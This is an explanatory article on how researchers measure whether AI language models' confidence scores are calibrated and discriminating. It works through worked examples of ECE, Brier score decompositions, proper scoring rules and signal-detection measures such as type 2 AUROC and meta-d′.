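# Calibration and discrimination in tests of whether AI models know their limits

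## What does it mean for a model to know its limits?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. People who rely on the answers therefore want to know how likely each one is to be correct. A model can supply this probability in several ways. Researchers test how good these probabilities are by marking many answers right or wrong and comparing the marks with the probabilities.

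A model's confidence score can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, because a cutoff between 99% and 100% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but calibration is very poor, because answers given with 99% confidence are never right.

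A recent experiment in mathematics found a milder version of this in a real system. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with differential equations. They asked the model to pick conjectures it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each before attempting it. An audit left 87 usable problems. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine, so it was clearly overconfident. The probabilities still had some value for ranking the problems, since the model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes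 and some of the problems had similar proof strategies.

These tests can show that a model "knows" its limits only in the sense that its confidence carries information about whether its answers are correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, adopts a functional definition of this kind. It doesn't require the model to have a separate faculty for monitoring itself, and research on animals uses similar measures. Psychologists call the wider subject metacognition, roughly thinking about one's own thinking, and usually divide it into monitoring (assessing how one is doing) and control (acting on that assessment). Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that the literature on language models often uses the word "metacognition" loosely. Calibration and discrimination concern only monitoring, so a model's confidence may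 be informative even if the model doesn't act on it.

### Why overseers want the number

Nobody can check every output of a system that produces thousands a day. People can use confidence scores to choose which outputs to check, which to block and which to pass on. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends having a person review any output that scores below a set threshold before anyone acts on it. It also recommends reviewing a random sample of outputs, whatever their scores, to catch failures that the scores miss.

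Such a rule can fail if the score lacks either property. Servajean and Servajean point out that poor calibration leads the user to misread the score, and that a score with no discrimination is uninformative. In its discussion of public services, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) also distinguishes having a score from having a useful one. It cites a warning that policies requiring human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what the reviewers can do.

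### Where a confidence signal comes from

A confidence signal is any number attached to an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of producing one and sorts them by whether they use the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of its words, or the consistency of its repeated answers. A fourth kind uses the model's internal states.

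The simplest method is to ask the model to follow its answer with a percentage for its confidence. This is easy and works with any chatbot, but the result depends heavily on how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open models in several formats. When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In another format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. A model with a 90% chance of being right would earn 0.7 points on average by answering, so it should not pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed 90% or more.

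*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is correct. On a set of hard factual questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

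Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking the model how confident it is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Cacioli averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a higher average counts as more confidence. This measure is finely graded, but it partly reflects fluency, so a correct answer in unusual wording scores low. It also requires access to the probabilities. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called P(True), in which the model is given the question and its own proposed answer, and the confidence is the probability it assigns to the token "True".

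Sampling uses the randomness in how models generate text to estimate their confidence. A tester might ask the same question ten times and use the share of the most common answer as that estimate. Since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, the better methods group replies by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample.

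A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It learns the weights from answers already marked right or wrong. A probe requires access to the inside of the model, and what its output means depends on what it was trained to predict. For example, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, which is different from predicting whether an answer is wrong.

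These signals are not interchangeable. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and their probes (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the probes and the sampling agreed moderately in most of their tests. Even two ways of asking for stated confidence correlated at 0.25 at most. The models they tested came from a single family and were far smaller than current frontier systems, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems. Still, a claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

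### Where the correctness label comes from

The other half of the data is the correctness label: 1 if the grader judges the answer right, 0 if not. The share of 1s is the model's accuracy on the test, also called the base rate. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade, but grading free text takes judgement. Researchers usually use a program for this, and its mistakes affect every later measure. When Ghosh and colleagues had people re-mark 200 graded outputs, the people agreed with the programs on 195. The other five were correct mathematical answers that a program had rejected because of their formatting.

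The scorer in the first two versions of Cacioli's study compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and tended to miss a right answer inside a longer sentence. Judged against 1,200 human labels, it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the scoring, with the models and their confidence unchanged, raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and moved it from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. The earlier main result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

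### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The constant model states 80% confidence in every answer, while the sorting model states either 99% or 90%.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
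| Sorting model | 99% | 600 | 588 | 12 | 98% |
| Sorting model | 90% | 400 | 212 | 188 | 53% |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an overseer tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. An overseer with time to check 400 of its answers has to pick them at random and will find about 80 of the 200 errors. The sorting model is overconfident, especially at its lower confidence level, where it states 90% confidence but is right only 53% of the time. Even so, an overseer who checks the 400 answers at that level will find 188 of the 200 errors. The danger is that an overseer who takes the 90% at face value will expect only 40 errors there.

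The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that are correct and cₖ their average confidence. Zero is the best score. Let each confidence level in the table form its own bin. The constant model has a single bin, with a gap of |0.80 − 0.80|, so its ECE is 0. For the sorting model the sum is

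0.6 × |0.98 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.53 − 0.90| = 0.006 + 0.148 = 0.154.

By this measure the constant model wins easily. Cacioli builds a similar pair of models and concludes that ECE ranks the wrong one higher. More generally, Lin and colleagues note that a predictor that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, whatever the base rate is. The constant model's perfect score also depends partly on the test. If it got only 60% right on harder questions, the same 80% confidence would produce an ECE of 0.2.

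Real systems resemble both invented models. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation on medical questions, reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, only 41.1% of its answers were correct, a larger gap than the sorting model's. On one of the question sets in that evaluation, GPT-6 Sol and a model called Jev had ECEs too close to tell apart (0.084 and 0.105), but GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an ECE of 0.331 but discriminated well, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. In the work of Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence resembled the constant model. On 842 questions, it had about half the ECE of agreement among samples, largely because it stayed close to the base rate, but it was a much worse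 guide to which answers were right.

Overconfidence is common in these results but not universal. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

### One problem under several names

Psychologists and weather forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed. Psychologists asked people how sure they were of a judgement or a memory. They later analysed the answers by adapting signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells two things apart. Forecasters had to judge statements such as "60% chance of rain", and learned to split one overall score into separate parts for calibration and discrimination. The two fields chose different terms, and machine learning has borrowed from both.

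| In plain words | Machine learning | Psychology | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the share correct | Calibration | Metacognitive calibration | Reliability |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | Discrimination, ranking | Metacognitive sensitivity, type 2 sensitivity | Resolution, discrimination |
| How often the answers are right | Accuracy | Type 1 performance | Base rate (of the event) |
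| The same confidence every time, equal to the base rate | Constant predictor | Zero sensitivity | Forecast of "climatology" |

The terms in each row are near matches, and a few are misleading. "Reliability" is the most misleading. In forecasting it means calibration, but Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list it among the names for sensitivity, which corresponds to discrimination.

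Fleming and Lau also treat calibration as another name for metacognitive bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence. The two are related, but a model with no bias on average can still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 70% confidence to one group of answers, of which 90% are right, and 90% confidence to an equally large group, of which 70% are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but its confidence in each group is off by 20 points. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, makes the same distinction for forecasts. It says that reliability over all forecasts together is the same as bias, while reliability within ranges of forecasts has a separate value for each range.

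Forecasters distinguish resolution from discrimination, and the Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* describes the two as inverses. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ across different forecasts. The sorting model's answers with 99% confidence are right 98% of the time, while those with 90% confidence are right only 53% of the time. Discrimination measures how much forecasts differ across different outcomes. The sorting model gives 99% confidence to 73.5% of its right answers and 6% of its wrong ones.

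## How does forecast verification split a score into reliability and resolution?

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened afterwards. Meteorologists had disagreed about how to do this for more than fifty years when Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). One problem was that forecasters could hedge by announcing whatever would earn the best score, even if they expected something else. Brier wanted a score that would give them no reason to do so.

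The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For a model's answers, the probability is the confidence c and the outcome is the correctness label y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = average of (c − y)²

An answer given with 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a model that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier's original formula counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every value. The figures below use the modern 0-to-1 scale.

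In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.095. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same probability every time, would do best by stating the actual frequency of rain, 30%, which would score 0.21. Stating 20% every time would score 0.22. The psychologist Yates (1982) gives the general rule in *External Correspondence*. If the base rate is b, always stating c scores b(1 − b) + (c − b)². The constant model of the running example, which always states its base rate of 80%, therefore scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

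Brier also reported a series of 85 real forecasts. It rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and after 7% of those below 20%. The forecasters were good at telling wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. The average score combines both results into one number.

### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated reliability from resolution in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His derivation is long, but a few lines of algebra give the same result.

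Suppose the model's confidence takes only a few distinct values, and group the answers by value. In the notation of the ECE formula, group k holds nₖ of the N answers, with confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. Within one group, each answer contributes

(cₖ − y)² = cₖ² − 2cₖy + y².

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the average of y in the group is aₖ. The group's average score is therefore

cₖ² − 2cₖaₖ + aₖ.

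Adding and subtracting aₖ² turns this into

(cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ).

Now average over the groups, weighting each by its size:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

Yates credits this two-part version to Frederick Sanders, who published it in 1963. Murphy's version splits the right-hand sum further. The weighted average of aₖ is the base rate b, so that sum equals b − Σₖ (nₖ/N) aₖ². The variance of the groups' accuracies is

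Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − b)² = Σₖ (nₖ/N) aₖ² − b².

Using this to replace Σₖ (nₖ/N) aₖ² gives Murphy's formula:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term uses the same gaps between confidence and accuracy as ECE but squares them, which gives large gaps extra weight. It measures error, so lower is better.

The resolution term measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy. It uses the confidence values only to group the answers, and Yates points out that one could calculate it even if the confidence labels weren't numbers.

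The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate. Weather forecasters don't affect the base rate of the events they predict, but when a model predicts whether its own answers are right, the base rate is its accuracy. This makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. Yates gives a medical example in which one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, where lower is better. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's, so the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. These are the scores each would have received by always stating the base rate, so the first did worse than that and the second did better. Similarly, a model that is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" scores 0.0475. A model that is right 60% of the time has an uncertainty term of 0.24 and would need excellent resolution to match that score.

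Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the formula more intuitively by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original set, a recalibrated set that replaces each forecast value with the accuracy observed at that value, and a set that always states the base rate. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the original score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base-rate forecasts. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecasts.

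### The running example

With accuracies of 98% and 53% in its two groups of answers, the sorting model has these terms:

Reliability = 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.98)² + 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.53)² = 0.0548

Resolution = 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.53 − 0.80)² = 0.0486

| Model | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
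| Sorting, as stated | 0.0548 | 0.0486 | 0.16 | 0.1662 |
| Sorting, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0486 | 0.16 | 0.1114 |

Like ECE, the Brier score ranks the constant model first. Separating its answers into two groups improves the sorting model's score by 0.0486, but mislabelling them worsens it by slightly more, almost entirely because it assigns 90% confidence to answers that are correct 53% of the time. Relabelling the two groups as 98% and 53% lowers its score to 0.1114, well below the constant model's.

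A forecaster with high resolution can therefore get a poor overall score because of bad calibration, even when that calibration could be repaired. A good overall score can also mask poor calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a low score shows good calibration as a common mistake.

Statistical correction can in principle always repair poor reliability, but it can't improve resolution, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates why with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other with 10%. Forecasting 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting each kind's true probability would score 0.09.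 Relabelling "50%" can't separate the two kinds of case, because both have the same label.

Something similar seems to happen when a language model states its confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the stated confidence of reasoning models with the output of probes. The probes had almost no reliability error, while the stated confidence was systematically too high. The probes also had higher resolution, meaning they separated right answers from wrong ones better. Recalibration could remove the overconfidence, but improving the resolution of stated confidence would require a better signal.

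Recalibration can help less in practice than the 0.1114 above suggests, or even do harm. That figure is optimistic because the new labels come from the same answers used to compute the score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes this problem for this kind of decomposition in general. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, reports results for 21 classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 30 sets of tabular data. Recalibrating XGBoost, which discriminated well but was badly calibrated, lowered its Brier score by 5% on average. Recalibrating CatBoost, which was already fairly well calibrated, raised its score by 2.2%. A constant model tested in the study had the best average rank for calibration and the worst for discrimination.

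The decomposition can also show that a forecaster is bad in both respects. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents' forecasts with market prices, a baseline that forecast at random had a very large reliability term and almost no resolution. The language-model agents had small reliability terms and substantial resolution, which in some cases was higher than the market's.

### What resolution leaves out

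Resolution does not depend on whether higher forecasts go with more or fewer events. Yates gives the example of a market analyst who only ever forecasts a 20% or a 70% chance that a stock will rise. When the analyst says 20%, the stock always rises, and when the analyst says 70%, it never does. The analyst's Brier score lies between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on how often they give each forecast, which is far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Yet the analyst has perfect resolution, and an investor who knew the pattern could profit by betting against the forecasts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the limiting case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. Its resolution is as high as possible, and its reliability term is 1. Type 2 AUROC, by contrast, falls when confidence is reversed.

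An investor needs B's track record to learn that B's forecasts are reversed. If a model's confidence were reversed in the same way, an overseer who simply checked its low-confidence answers would check the wrong ones.

Perfect resolution is also an odd target for factual questions. Yates gives the example of asking whether the Suez or Panama Canal is longer. People with perfect resolution would always know whether their answer was right, but with only two options, anyone who knew their answer was wrong would also know the right one. High resolution therefore partly requires knowledge that would have prevented the errors.

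Finally, resolution reduces a pattern of accuracies to one number. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) notes that two sets of judgments with the same resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds. Suppose two calibrated models are each right half the time. One gives 70% confidence to half of its answers and 30% to the rest. The other gives 90% to a fifth of its answers and 40% to the rest. Both have a resolution of 0.04. An overseer who accepts only answers with at least an 85% chance of being right can use a fifth of the second model's answers and none of the first's. An overseer who wants to discard answers with less than a 35% chance of being right can discard half of the first model's and none of the second's.

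### Proper scoring rules

Brier wanted a score that removed the incentive to hedge, a property that now has a formal definition. Suppose a model states probability p that its answer is right, and the true probability is q. A scoring rule is proper if no other p gives a better expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other p gives a worse one.

The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

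which is lowest when p = q and nowhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The plain distance between p and the outcome isn't proper. If the true chance is 70%, honestly stating 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42, while claiming to be certain gives 0.30. A model trained to minimise that distance would learn to exaggerate. With the Brier score, honesty gives 0.21 and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

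ECE has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reward a model for separating the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The sorting model would have an ECE of 0 whether it stated confidences of 98% and 53% or stated 80% every time.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that Murphy's split works for every strictly proper score. Let s(p, q) be the expected score of stating p when the true chance is q. Two quantities follow from it:

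- The entropy e(q) = s(q, q) is the expected score of an honest and fully informed forecast. For the Brier score it is q(1 − q).
- The divergence d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q) is the extra cost of stating p instead of q. For the Brier score it is (p − q)².

The average score is then

Score = Σₖ (nₖ/N) d(cₖ, aₖ) − Σₖ (nₖ/N) d(b, aₖ) + e(b),

which is again reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Some recent work uses other names for these terms. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) calls reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination".

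The most important other case is the logarithmic score, also called log loss. It is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its entropy is Shannon's, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

e(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

d(c, a) = a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c))

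With the logarithmic score, the resolution term is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. The constant model scores 0 − 0 + 0.5004 = 0.5004, and the sorting model scores 0.1810 − 0.1650 + 0.5004 = 0.5164. Lower is better, so the constant model again scores better. Recalibration reduces the sorting model's score to 0.3354.

The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank the same two models differently. If the sorting model's stated confidence for its weaker group were 88% instead of 90%, its Brier score would be 0.1605, still slightly worse than the constant model's 0.16, but its logarithmic score would be 0.4869, better than the constant model's 0.5004. Bröcker proves that uncalibrated forecasts have no general ranking, even when one contains all the information in the other. If both are calibrated, the more informative forecast does at least as well on every proper score.

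Yates preferred Brier's score to the logarithmic score because a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average logarithmic score infinite.

### Sharpness

Resolution is easy to confuse with sharpness, which is how extreme the stated probabilities are. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization, describes sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence is as sharp as possible but has no resolution. If the sorting model gave its two groups probabilities of 100% and 0%, it would be much sharper, but its resolution would still be 0.0486 and its Brier score would rise to 0.224.

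Sharpness and resolution are equal for a calibrated model if sharpness means the variance of the stated values. Each stated value then equals the accuracy of its group, so the stated values and the group accuracies have the same variance. This may be why authors sometimes use the words interchangeably. Bröcker mentions "sharpness" as another name for the resolution term, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses it for the part of Sanders's formula that combines resolution and uncertainty.

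### Yates's covariance decomposition

Yates proposed a different partition, which needs no groups and works for confidence that takes any value:

Brier = b(1 − b) + Var(c) + (c̄ − b)² − 2 Cov(c, y)

Here c̄ is the average confidence, Var(c) is the variance of the confidence values and Cov(c, y) is their covariance with the correctness labels. The squared difference (c̄ − b)² measures only overall over- or underconfidence, which Murphy's reliability term combines with errors at particular confidence levels. The covariance equals b(1 − b) times the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. It is negative when average confidence is higher in wrong answers, as it would be for Analyst B.

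For the sorting model the formula gives

0.16 + 0.0019 + 0.0237 − 2 × 0.0097 = 0.1662.

The model's average confidence is 95.4% and its accuracy is 80%, and the square of that difference is 0.0237. The covariance is small because average confidence is 96.6% when the model is right and 90.5% when it is wrong, a gap of only six points. Recalibration would raise the covariance to 0.0486, the same as the resolution. Yates's covariance thus measures how far the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, while Murphy's resolution measures how far they would if each were replaced by the model's actual accuracy at that confidence.

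### When the three terms don't add up

Murphy's formula is exact if every distinct confidence value has its own group. Token probabilities and probe outputs can take almost any value, so evaluators usually put nearby values in the same bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the formula then needs two more terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

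The within-bin variance measures how much confidence varies inside the bins. The within-bin covariance, which includes a factor of two, measures how closely that variation follows correctness. In an example with 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, leaving out both terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. The error was much smaller in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which used ten bins. It was 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence and at most 0.001 for the probes.

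In the running example, suppose an evaluator puts everything from 90% to 100% in one bin. All of the sorting model's answers then fall in that bin, and its measured resolution drops from 0.0486 to 0. The reliability term becomes 0.0237, and the three terms add up to 0.1837 instead of 0.1662. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.0019 and subtracting the within-bin covariance of 0.0194 corrects the total. With a single bin, the five-term formula is the same as Yates's.

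Experts disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution because recalibration can't easily remove them. In this example, that gives a reliability of 0.0237 and a "generalised resolution" of 0.0175. Siegert's method of comparing scores adds them to reliability instead, which gives a reliability of 0.0062 and a resolution of 0. Both versions add up to the correct Brier score, but neither recovers the reliability of 0.0548 and resolution of 0.0486 found by keeping the two confidence levels separate.

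## How does signal detection theory measure self-knowledge?

Participants in psychology experiments often rate their confidence on a scale such as 1 to 4. A 4 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so it can't be checked against how often the participant is right in the way a weather forecaster's stated probability can be checked against how often it rains. Psychologists therefore needed measures that depend only on whether higher ratings go with right answers. Signal detection theory provided them because it separates an observer's ability to discriminate from any general leaning towards one answer.

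### Telling two things apart

In one detection task that Servajean and Servajean gave to language models, the model reads a sentence from which someone may have deleted a "the" and has to say whether the word is missing. Answering such a question is the type 1 task. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence produces internal evidence for a deletion. This evidence is noisy, so its values for intact sentences form a bell curve, and its values for sentences with a deletion form a second bell curve that is further to the right but overlaps the first. The model answers "deleted" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

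The hit rate is the share of sentences with a deletion that the model calls "deleted", and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls "deleted". Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and for the criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

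c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.841) is 1. If the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the peaks and is 0 if the model favours neither answer.

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%. Then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0. If the model answered "deleted" more readily, its hit rate might rise to 93.3% and its false-alarm rate to 30.9%. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%. But d′ would still be 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, while c would fall to −0.5.

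### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the type 2 task, the observer judges whether its own answer is correct. A type 2 hit is a right answer given with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence. If 99% counts as high confidence and 90% as low, the sorting model of the running example has these results:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
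| Right answers | 588 hits | 212 misses |
| Wrong answers | 12 false alarms | 188 correct rejections |

Its type 2 hit rate is 588/800 = 0.735, and its type 2 false-alarm rate is 12/200 = 0.06.

With more than two confidence levels, we can draw the line between high and low confidence at each level in turn, and each placement gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates produces the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve is the type 2 AUROC.

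The sorting model's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.06, 0.735) to (1, 1). With a single point between the corners, the area is

(1 + 0.735 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.8375.

The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For the sorting model, the right answer has higher confidence in 69.1% of these right-wrong pairs and the two tie in another 29.3%, so the area is again 0.8375. The constant model's answers always tie, so its area is 0.5, the value when confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

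The area depends only on the order of the confidence levels. It would be the same if the sorting model had given 60% and 20% instead of 99% and 90%, so it cannot show the overconfidence that worsened the model's Brier score.

Psychologists measure metacognitive bias separately, most simply by averaging the ratings. In *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, Guggenmos and Wyart (2022) describe an observer who gives the second-lowest rating to every right answer and the lowest to every wrong one, and who is therefore badly underconfident but discriminates perfectly. They also warn that bias is harder to measure than it seems. For example, people seem most overconfident on difficult tasks, but random errors alone can produce that pattern.

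Fleming and Lau explain why the d′ formula fails when applied to type 2 rates. For the sorting model, it would give z(0.735) − z(0.06) = 2.18. The formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. But when the model wrongly calls an intact sentence "deleted", the evidence comes from the tail of the "intact" curve beyond the criterion, which is highest at the criterion and falls away from there. In simulations, the resulting "type 2 d′" changes with the observer's metacognitive bias, which it should exclude. The area under the type 2 ROC curve doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the evidence distributions.

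### Why better answerers look more self-aware

A different problem with the area is that it depends on how good the observer is at the type 1 task. An observer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. Half of the guesses are right, but nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones, so even perfect introspection could not sort them. As d′ rises, fewer answers are guesses and sorting becomes easier.

Signal detection theory gives the best possible area for each d′. The values below are for an ideal observer that favours neither answer, whose bell curves are equally wide, and that bases its confidence on exactly the evidence that decided its answer.

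| d′ | Accuracy | Best possible type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A model with an area of 0.66 may therefore be using all the information it has. Another model with a d′ of 3 might have confidence only as good as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5. Its area would be about 0.73, so it would look more self-aware than the first model despite leaving much of its information unused.

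This has misled researchers studying people. Guggenmos and Wyart cite a meta-analysis of metacognition in schizophrenia that found a deficit in patients only in studies that did not control for performance on the type 1 task. Fleming and Lau raise a similar problem with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the worst performers on a test misjudge their own performance the most. Even ideal observers would judge themselves less accurately if they had less information about the task.

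An overseer who only wants to decide which of a model's answers to check can still use the area without correcting for d′, since it doesn't matter for that purpose why the confidence is informative. The area's dependence on d′ matters when someone compares how well two models monitor themselves.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

In 2012 the psychologists Maniscalco and Lau proposed measuring confidence in the same units as the answers. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, describes how to estimate it:

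1. Count the answers for every combination of true category, response and confidence rating.
2. Calculate d′ and c from the responses, ignoring the ratings.
3. Choose a trial value m for meta-d′, and trial positions for the cutoffs between confidence levels on each side of the criterion. Keep the relative criterion, c divided by d′, at its observed value, so that the fit can't explain the ratings by changing the observer's preference for one response.
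4. Use the bell curves to calculate the probability of each rating, given the true category and the response. This is the area between two neighbouring cutoffs, divided by the whole area on that side of the criterion.
5. Calculate how likely the observed ratings would be with these values, and adjust m and the cutoffs until this likelihood is as high as possible. The final m is meta-d′.

If P(y | i, j) is the calculated probability of rating y for category i and response j, and n(y, i, j) is the number of times it occurred, the likelihood in step 5 is proportional to the product

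L = ∏ P(y | i, j)ⁿ⁽ʸ' ⁱ' ʲ⁾

over all combinations.

With only two confidence levels and no preference for either response, one can find meta-d′ by solving two equations. Let t be the distance from the criterion to the confidence cutoff, and let Φ be the reverse of z, which turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion. Then

type 2 hit rate = Φ(m/2 − t) / Φ(m/2)

type 2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−m/2 − t) / Φ(−m/2).

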